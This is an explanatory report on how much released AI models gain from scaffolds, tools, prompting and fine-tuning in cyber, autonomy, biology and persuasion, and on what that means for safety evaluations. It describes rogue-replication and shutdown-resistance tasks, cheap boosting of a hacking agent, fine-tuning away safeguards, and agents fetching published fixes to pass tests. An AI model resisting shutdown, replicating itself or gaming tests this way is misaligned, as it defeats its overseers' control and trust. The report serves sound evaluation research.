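# How much released AI models gain from scaffolds, tools, prompting and fine-tuning in different risk domains

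## What can change after a model is released

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can become more capable after its developer has tested and released it, without being retrained from scratch. Users can connect the model to a search engine, write better instructions for it, run it inside software that lets it work in steps, let it work for longer, or briefly train it further. A post-release gain is any resulting increase in what people can make the model do.

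Such gains matter for safety because developers and governments rely on tests done before release. If testers fail to get a model to break into a network, its developer may release it with light safeguards, even though testers with better tools or more patience might have succeeded. Developers and governments therefore need to know where released models gain the most and how those gains affect the warning an evaluation gives. Hacking and autonomous work may gain the most, because a model has to act in steps there and the software around it matters a lot, but this needs to be checked against experiments.

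This report covers four risk domains. Cyber means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Autonomy means carrying out long tasks without human direction, which would also help a system act outside its operators' control. Biology means help with making biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do, and in experiments AI-written text can be as persuasive as text written by humans.

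### The parts of a working system

A model's core is its weights, a very large collection of numbers, each of which sets the strength of one connection in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, and afterwards they stay fixed unless someone trains the model again. A product contains more than weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other applications. Most post-release gains come from changes to the surrounding system rather than to the weights.

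Prompting means choosing the wording of the input, for example by putting three solved sums before a fourth or asking the model to reason step by step. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a calculator. The model writes a request as text, and ordinary software runs it and adds the answer to the model's input. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that manages these exchanges over many steps. A coding scaffold might send the model a bug report, run the command that the model writes in reply, return the error message, and repeat until the program passes its tests.

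*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that an agent needs a loop, a tool and some memory to work at all, and that a few simple additions then raise its success rate steeply. Under this hypothesis, further engineering improves safety and convenience but helps the agent solve few extra tasks. The support is thin, though one deliberately minimal scaffold reportedly solved about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. If the hypothesis is right, the size of a post-release gain depends heavily on how good the testers' scaffold already was.

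A token budget caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write on one task. An agent with a small budget may stop halfway through a long debugging job that it would have finished with a larger one. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples and, unlike the other changes, alters the model's weights. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images.

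Elicitation is the effort to make a model show its full ability during a test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this is done at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do by themselves. Staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and afterwards check whether the token budget was sufficient. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

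In cyber, the common test is the capture-the-flag task. The tester hides a string of characters, for instance in a file that only an administrator can open. The agent succeeds if it returns the string, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt.

METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people with relevant experience on the tasks, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another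 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Who can make each change

The changes possible after a model is released depend on who holds its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

| Change | Example | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adding solved examples to a question | Any user | Anyone |
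| Tools and scaffold | Letting the model run code and read the errors | The developer, and any customer who builds software on the model | Anyone |
| Token budget | Letting an agent work ten times as long | Paying users, up to the provider's limits | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on a specialist's worked examples | The developer, and customers where it sells the service | Anyone with the data and some computing power |

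Fine-tuning a closed model can be cheap where the provider allows it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) includes a trial on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in which two jobs cost \$17.42 and \$37.95. The customers never handled the weights and could not see which training method OpenAI used, and the job log recorded a safety evaluation. The main difference from open-weight models is that the provider can inspect requests, refuse a job or close an account. Bengio and colleagues point out that bad actors can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its protections. Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

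### A common scale for unlike gains

A gain of ten percentage points in one domain cannot be compared directly with the same gain in another, because tests use different scales and baselines. A hacking test may report the share of capture-the-flag tasks solved, which starts near zero. A biology test may use multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%. A persuasion experiment may report movement on a scale of agreement, which is not a success rate. Even on a single test, the meaning of a ten-point gain depends on the starting score. A rise from 5% to 15% triples the successes, while a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of the failures.

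Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, met this problem when they tried to compare improvements from many unrelated papers. Their subject was what they called post-training enhancements, and the term is wider than post-release gain. It takes in everything that follows the first, expensive stage of training (pre-training), including work that a developer finishes before release. They sorted the techniques into five types:

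- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something new, such as a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the input text.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution choice enhancements produce many candidate answers and pick one, by majority vote for example.
- Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning.

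As a common currency they took the compute-equivalent gain, where compute means the calculations spent on training. The definition has four steps.

1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute *C* and measure its score *p* on some test.
2. Apply the enhancement to the same model and measure the new score *p\**.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
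4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

A gain of 5 therefore means that the enhancement raised this score as much as five times the training compute would have. The third step is the hard one because nobody trains a new model to find the exact *C′*. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one. The larger model's compute is then too little to reach *p\**, so the ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the true gain. Where no such pair existed, they sometimes fitted a line. For example, one method of checking mathematical reasoning step by step raised a score by 8 points, and 200 times the training compute had raised it by 20. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the method was equivalent to 200 to the power 8/20, or about 8, times the training compute.

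### The Toolformer example

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. They gave the model a few examples of tool requests written into sentences, then had it insert candidate requests into a large body of ordinary text. They ran the requests, kept those whose answers made the following words easier for the model to predict by at least a set margin, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting text. In use, the software pauses the model when it has written a request, runs the tool, inserts the answer and lets the model continue.

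The comparison was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no tools. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Toolformer | Toolformer, tools switched off | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (T-REx) | 53.5 | 34.9 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 40.4 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| Date questions (Dateset) | 27.3 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 46.7 | 65.9 |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, about 20 times the 1.5 × 10²² used for GPT-J. After fine-tuning to use tools, GPT-J beat GPT-3 on facts, arithmetic and dates, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests exceeds 20. On general knowledge it lost to GPT-3 but beat the 66-billion-parameter OPT, so the gain there is at least 7. The translation tool did not significantly improve its answers to questions in foreign languages, so Davidson and colleagues set that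 gain at 1, meaning none. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original training compute.

Plain GPT-J scored 7.5 on the arithmetic problems. With the tools switched off, the fine-tuned model scored about 7 points higher, and the calculator added about 26 more. Schick and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models and found that most tools made little difference below roughly 775 million parameters. A model may therefore be too weak to use a tool that its successor will use well.

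The same scores show that a fixed number of points can represent very different increases in compute. Between GPT-J and GPT-3, a twentyfold increase in compute, TriviaQA rose by 22 points and T-REx by about 8. If scores climb steadily with the logarithm of compute, a ten-point gain corresponds to a factor of about 4 in compute on TriviaQA and about 46 on T-REx. The exact multiples are unreliable because they come from only two models, which belong to different families. But such a wide gap between two question-and-answer tests is a reason not to compare raw points across cyber and persuasion.

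### The survey's range and its limits

Most of the techniques in the survey gave gains above 5, and many gave gains above 20, but the size varied widely. Showing a model a few solved examples gave a gain of about 2 on some tests and more than 26 on another. Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers gave a gain of more than 26 on school mathematics, at 200 times the usual running cost. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers, combined with majority voting, gave a gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests but only about 6 on two easier ones. A fitted line implied a gain of 1.2 million for one of those mathematics tests, but Davidson and colleagues considered estimates of that kind implausible.

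Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute of the original training run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The compute for training GPT-4 cost an estimated \$50 million or so, so 1% is around \$500,000 and 0.01% is around \$5,000. These figures exclude labour. The step-by-step checking method needed 800,000 human judgements, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds each.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They used scores from papers whose authors had an incentive to choose tests that favored their technique. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, and nearly all are specific to a task, whereas extra training compute tends to help across tasks. An estimate can also be high only because more compute doesn't help on that test. Estimates can also change a lot with the choice of models and questions. For chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason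 step by step, data from Google's PaLM models gave a gain of 9 or more on several tests. When Davidson and colleagues redid the estimate with a better-trained family of models and less mathematical questions, seven of the eight tests gave gains between 1.2 and 2, and the eighth gave no usable estimate.

The problem is worse for cyber and autonomy, because a bare language model cannot run code or browse the web, however much compute went into its training. No *C′* would let it match an agent on such tasks, so the ratio loses its meaning. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one scaffold with another instead. The survey has two figures for agents. One is a gain above 10 at writing short programs, which a bare model can also do. The other is a gain of about 400 on a question-answering test, but it is very uncertain because it comes from a line fitted to only two data points. Neither figure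 covers the long, interactive work that makes up cyber and autonomy.

The models date from 2020 to 2023, and several of the techniques have since become part of ordinary training. Developers now train models to write out their reasoning, for example, so a prompt that asks for it adds less. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarized the survey as 16 methods that used under 1% of the training compute and gave an improvement equal to about five times the training. That fairly describes the middle of the range but omits the spread, and two of the 16 methods had no estimate. But later models may have more room to gain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that enhancements scale much further with reasoning models, because users can often raise the computing power spent on each answer.

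### Ability that testers miss and ability that arrives later

Some post-release gains come from abilities the model already had at release but testers did not elicit. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that differences in elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than differences between model versions did. Testers are more likely to miss abilities when their access is short. Outside evaluators with little time before a release can try basic prompts and look for obvious weaknesses, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that their elicitation may be shallow. Tests with large token budgets can also underestimate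 a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) raised token budgets but used only one simple scaffold, so its results are a conservative lower bound on what the models can do.

In other cases, the tools, data or models that produce the improvement did not exist when the model was released. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers connected instances of GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and a liquid-handling robot, and the resulting agent synthesised several chemicals. A test of GPT-4 alone could not have measured this ability. New training data or a newer model can also add abilities that earlier tests could not measure. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds that raised weaker models' scores without changing their weights. Some of this improvement was narrow. On one test, the best scaffolds turned regularities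 in the questions into fixed rules, and errors persisted on the hardest items. Even so, evaluators cannot test a model at release with scaffolds built by models that do not exist yet.

The line between abilities that testers missed and abilities that later tools added is blurry. One test is whether a competent team, with enough time and the tools available on release day, would have found the ability. Such a team probably would have found the Claude result, since building a better scaffold mostly took effort. It could not have built an agent that depends on a later model's help. The distinction matters because testers with more time and money can miss less, but they can't measure the effect of tools that don't exist yet.

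Abilities that testers miss and abilities added after release both shorten the warning interval, the time between an evaluation that shows a dangerous ability approaching and the moment the ability can be used. When testers miss an ability, the warning comes late, possibly after the ability is already in use. When a new tool or training set adds one, the evaluation may have been accurate when it was run, but the danger arrives sooner than it would have with the next model. Davidson and colleagues therefore advised treating any measurement of dangerous ability as a lower bound, and proposed a safety buffer that triggers protective measures early.

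## How much better scaffolds add to autonomous agents

In March 2024, METR published an early and careful experiment on how large a safety buffer to leave for later improvements to autonomous agents. METR had in mind improvements by a developer that keeps refining its model between rounds of testing, and by outsiders who steal the weights. Its staff improved the software around GPT-4 as well as they could and counted how many more tasks the model completed.

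### METR's measurement of 2024

METR wrote four scaffolds of rising complexity, which roughly retraced its own progress over the previous year:

- *Basic* gave the model a short prompt and two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python.
- *Chat* used OpenAI's message format and let the model call its tools through OpenAI's function-calling syntax.
- *All tools* added structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and vision, and made the agent more robust.
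- *All tools + RM* had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model, which was a copy of the same model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose one of the eight.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. Agents had to build small web services, repair broken servers, estimate unknown quantities and answer hard questions using a browser. METR had kept all the tasks out of its development work. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a shortage of tokens does not explain the failures.

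In the basic scaffold, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before post-training, even with a worked example in its prompt. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in the same scaffold. The difference came from OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions. This gain was about as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, which METR measured in its best scaffold. METR's own improvements then raised the June version's score from 30% to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points. If the two margins are independent, the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points.

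METR took this as some evidence that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. METR's staff had put real effort into prompts, tools and a reward model, and should have found large gains if they were easy to reach. The raw model did have large gains left, so METR advised testers to fine-tune a model for instruction-following and basic agency before evaluating it.

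METR also gave reasons to doubt its numbers. It had partly chosen tasks on which such agents had some success, which can exaggerate the differences between them. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% is probably too low and its estimate of OpenAI's contribution too high. Other limitations suggest that the gain from elicitation could be larger than METR measured. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights, and it left out obvious techniques such as fine-tuning on human demonstrations. It had also tuned its methods for GPT-4 and reused them for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may have overstated the difference between the two models, against which it compared the gain from elicitation. Dangerous abilities may also be further from what OpenAI had already trained for, which would leave more easy gains. METR expected that there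 was still substantial room for improvement.

METR also ran the same model in two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, a loop in which the agent reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. Both agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold. So a poor scaffold could easily lower a model's performance, while METR's better scaffolds added little. Much of the later evidence shows the same pattern.

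### Commercial coding agents against plain scaffolds

By 2026 there were far more polished scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These are commercial coding agents with elaborate prompts, and each company optimizes its agent for its own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares them with the two general scaffolds METR used for most of its time-horizon figures. One is a ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, is more complicated. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions, several more rate the proposals, and then only the best proposal runs.

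METR compared the scaffolds by bootstrapping, resampling the data many times and recomputing both time horizons each time. Two equal scaffolds would each win in about half the samples. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything Codex did worse. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR suspected that Claude Code might need more tokens, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million per task, but the time horizon barely changed in preliminary results.

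Judging from the transcripts, one reason may be that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it progresses, whereas METR's agents had nobody to talk to. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code drew up a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution was weak, and submitted it anyway. METR's connection to the two products was also unpolished, and better prompting might have helped moderately. A version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained for Codex might also have done better, though METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

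Agents' results also vary from run to run, so a small gap between two scaffolds may be chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore reran unchanged setups and compared the differences between scaffolds with the differences between reruns. They tested seven models in Claude Code, its open-source rival OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, which they split into the 45 hardest tasks and a larger pool of 445 that they could score. On the hard tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13%, both when they switched scaffolds and when they reran the same one.

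Four of the models also ran on the larger pool. Eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds there were within 5 points, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average. The larger differences depended on the model. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, and this gap coincided with OpenCode not continuing replies that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Changing the model made a much larger difference than changing the scaffold. In Claude Code, the weakest of the seven models solved 10 or 11 of the 45 hard tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37.

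Liu and Han also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold on a fixed model. Scores did not improve significantly across the releases, and token use nearly doubled. This comes close to directly measuring what a user gains by updating the scaffold and keeping the same model, at least for one product on coding tasks.

Web tools complicate such tests. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the internet. If they had kept the runs, they would have recorded a large gain from web access that had little to do with skill at repairing software.

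Private tasks avoid some of that problem. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used repair tasks from private company code and contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs, and compared each vendor's own scaffold with a neutral one on 80 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. For Opus, Anthropic's scaffold trailed by 9 points on the 61 repair tasks but led by about 24 on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data and treats it as something to replicate. Arjmandi planned the study to detect differences of roughly 12 points, so it could have missed a modest average advantage.

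Smaller studies of coding agree. *BC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on work in a specialized language for business software. On bug fixing, it found no significant difference between Claude Code and GitHub Copilot running the same model, but significant differences in both comparisons between models. It made only four matched comparisons in all. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that the choice between a stronger and a weaker Claude model mattered more than any other factor it varied in the laboratory, accounting for about half the variance in results. Its production data showed no gap between model tiers, perhaps because developers give harder work to the stronger model.

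*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that scaffolds running the same model differed by 0 to 8 points in pass rate and by up to 40 times in tokens per solved task. A better scaffold may therefore make a job much cheaper for a user with limited money, even where it hardly changes which jobs the model can do.

### Where the scaffold changed the result a lot

Several experiments outside ordinary bug fixing found much larger effects. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace tested models on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He registered his hypotheses before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the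 model write a complete plan before it could use any tools.

The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. The model answered 56% correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest, but not on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap. The gap on the harder questions also varied between companies. It was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

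Three features of the experiment make the 28 points hard to interpret:

- The ReAct loop had a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, including a full web browser in place of web search. The two structured scaffolds, which shared their tools, had nearly equal advantages over it for Opus in the statistical model. This is what one would expect if the tools accounted for much of the gap.
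- The 28 points leave out runs that a fault between Anthropic's web-fetching tool and the test software had spoiled. If those runs count as wrong answers the gap is 14 points. Neither figure is clean, since questions that led to failed fetches may not be typical.
- Starace had planned to let the models reason before answering but switched this off to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model plan may partly replace the reasoning that it would otherwise have done by itself.

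A more striking case involved a scaffold that had been good enough for earlier models. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests agents under common conditions, had built CORE-Agent for CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent gets the code and data of a published paper and must reproduce particular results. In December 2025 the team reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, what happened when the researcher Nicholas Carlini replaced CORE-Agent with Claude Code.

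| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5's last rise in Claude Code, to 95%, came from the team correcting grading errors by hand rather than from the scaffold. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists only one run for each of these entries, so the smaller gaps could be noise, but a 36-point jump is much less likely to be.

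The team offered two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. METR's results favor the second explanation. It tested Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and a bare ReAct loop and found no advantage for Claude Code. If the model needed Claude Code to perform well, it should have done worse in the bare loop. The tasks differ, so this isn't conclusive. Tuning can matter. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another.

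Memory management also explains some of the large gaps. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long job soon fills it. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, modified a coding scaffold to shorten old tool results as space ran out and to respond when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a 20,480-token window, the modified scaffold raised the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, and it also helped three other models without retuning. The leading commercial models have much larger windows, so the result probably matters most for people who run open-weight models on modest hardware.

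Memory can greatly affect a leading model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people need. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced some of its models' poor results to the official test software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it (compaction), the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

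In September, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with results for a newer model in two harnesses. The model's best reported score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The two best scores came from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, so the fair comparison is within each row.

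| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the highest effort the gap is 36 points. With the better memory, Astra scored nearly as well without extra reasoning as with the maximum, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's plainer test leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. Mixing results from the two harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had itself compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

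The Provider Adapter is the better guide for a safety tester, who needs to know what people can make the model do. It uses features that OpenAI already offered its customers, so a test in the Standard harness would have understated what an ordinary developer could do with Astra on the day of release.

### Whether released models hold large unused ability

Researchers disagree about how much untapped ability released models still have. One argument that little remains is that developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to complete tasks, and have strong commercial reasons to do this well for coding agents. This training should bring out most of the ability that is easy to reach, at least on tasks and token budgets similar to those in training. METR's two null results and Liu and Han's comparisons fit this view. Stronger models may also need less help because they can write their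 own tools. Astra wrote board parsers, planners and search programs for each game when ARC Prize let it run code. Larger token budgets can still improve results, but they may cost so much that buying the next model is a better use of the money.

People who hold this view can also roughly estimate the most that testers could be missing on messier tasks. They can assume that with better scaffolding the model could do as well on those tasks as it does on similarly hard tasks of the kind it trained on. If that level of performance would not be dangerous, then neither is whatever the testers missed. The weakest part of this argument is judging which tasks are similarly hard, since nobody has a good way to compare the difficulty of a week of unsupervised work in the world with that of a set of software bugs.

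The best counterargument is that the null results come from coding, where developers have already spent the most effort. A program can check automatically whether a bug fix works, so developers can train on such tasks in bulk, and many companies compete to build scaffolds for them. Tasks without an automatic check get less training and fewer scaffolds. METR made a similar point in 2024, warning that dangerous abilities might lie further from what OpenAI had trained for. Also, if testers find nothing in two weeks, that shows little about what thousands of users will find over three years. Even in coding, heavier elicitation once nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

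*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world ability came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's time-horizon chart misses it because METR does not test models inside those products. A reply from METR's side says that METR has tested models in both. But the reply also acknowledges that METR has too few long tasks, so it is harder to dismiss the critic's broader claim that the chart misses recent improvement. Developers of commercial scaffolds put a lot of work into managing memory over long sessions, so METR's tests may be weakest on the tasks where those scaffolds would help most.

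On present evidence, better scaffolds add little to coding agents if the testers' original scaffold was competent and suited the model. It is much less clear that gains are small in other work. The gaps between scaffolds were 28 points on GAIA and 36 on CORE-Bench, though a weak or mismatched baseline probably explains a good part of both. Testers can guard against a bad baseline without much effort. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, and reading the transcripts can reveal that a model has lost track of its own plans.

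### Which tests come close to dangerous autonomy

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it considered two ways autonomy could become dangerous. One is automated AI research, which METR defines as AI systems making AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other is rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself and keeps itself running outside human control. None of the scaffold comparisons directly tests either.

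METR said its 2024 tasks were not meant to test dangerous autonomy. Question answering, estimation and abstract puzzles made up 61% of the weight. The tasks closest to dangerous autonomy made up 10%. They were keeping a program alive while another program tried to shut it down, imitating a particular person's voice through an online service, two very easy hacking exercises and one small machine-learning experiment. GAIA tests the work of an office assistant. ARC Prize says its own games have fixed rules and closed goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

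SWE-bench Verified is somewhat closer to AI research, which involves a lot of programming, but fixing a known bug doesn't involve choosing what to build. CORE-Bench is closer still because it uses real scientific papers. However, it includes only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes, and it asks for particular results rather than a full reproduction.

The time horizon has the most direct link to a safety decision. METR judged that further development of models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk partly by extrapolating the horizon aggressively over the next six months, so a scaffold that lengthened the horizon would directly affect that judgment. METR estimated this model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects all scaffolds equally, but a modest gain from a better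 scaffold would still be hard to detect.

Rogue replication is the harder case, because an agent would have to manage money, servers and its own plans for days or weeks. This probably depends heavily on what the scaffold lets the model remember. Small gains on bug fixes are weak evidence of how much a better scaffold would help with replication, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much ability a scaffold with poor memory can hide.

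## How far a small budget improves a hacking agent

Better scaffolds added little to commercial coding agents, whose developers had already spent heavily on training and tuning them. Someone who runs a free model in a plain scaffold may have more to gain, because they start from a weaker position. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured how far such an attacker could improve a hacking agent with less than \$36 of computing in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). The share of easy tasks the agent solved rose from 58% to about 81%, and most of that gain came from letting it try again after it failed.

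### The experiment

The attacker in this scenario has no expert help, stronger model to consult or outside information, so the only feedback comes from the target. Wei and colleagues chose this restriction because outside help would make it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model. They also limited the attacker's compute, because legal proposals do. SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered modified versions of a model if the fine-tuning stayed within a set amount of compute. Their limit was 8 GPU-hours, or one Nvidia H100 chip running for eight hours, which they priced using Amazon's rental rates.

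The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that is good at programming. Wei and colleagues ran it in the NYU CTF Agent, an existing scaffold for security contests, after removing the tool that let the model give up. By default an attempt ended after 20 rounds, and in each round the model issued a request and read the result.

Wei and colleagues used three sets of capture-the-flag tasks. InterCode CTF has 100 tasks from a contest for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 from a university's annual competition, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions. Ten of the InterCode tasks could not be solved because they needed servers that had gone offline, images the model could not read, or a missing file. They divided the other 90 into 54 development tasks, which the attacker could practise on, and 36 test tasks with a similar spread of difficulty.

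They tried five ways to improve the agent:

- *More attempts.* The agent starts the task again from scratch until it succeeds or the budget runs out.
- *Longer attempts.* The limit of 20 rounds goes up.
- *Revised prompts.* After each failure, the model reads the record of the failed attempt and writes advice for the next one.
- *Training on its own successes.* The attacker runs the agent once through the development tasks, keeps the 33 successful attempts and fine-tunes the model on them.
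- *Revised workflow.* The model rewrites the part of the scaffold that decides how it plans and uses tools, and the attacker keeps the version that scores best on the development tasks.

An attacker spends budget on extra attempts, longer attempts and revised prompts during the attack. The training and the workflow revision happen beforehand, and their benefits can carry over to other targets.

### Scoring several attempts

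The study reports pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Running the agent exactly *k* times would give a noisy answer, so Wei and colleagues ran it 12 times on each task and calculated the chance from those runs. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*, and the top counts the picks that contain only failures. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Suppose a benchmark had just three tasks, and the agent solved them in 6, 3 and 0 of its 12 runs:

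| Task | Successes in 12 runs | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

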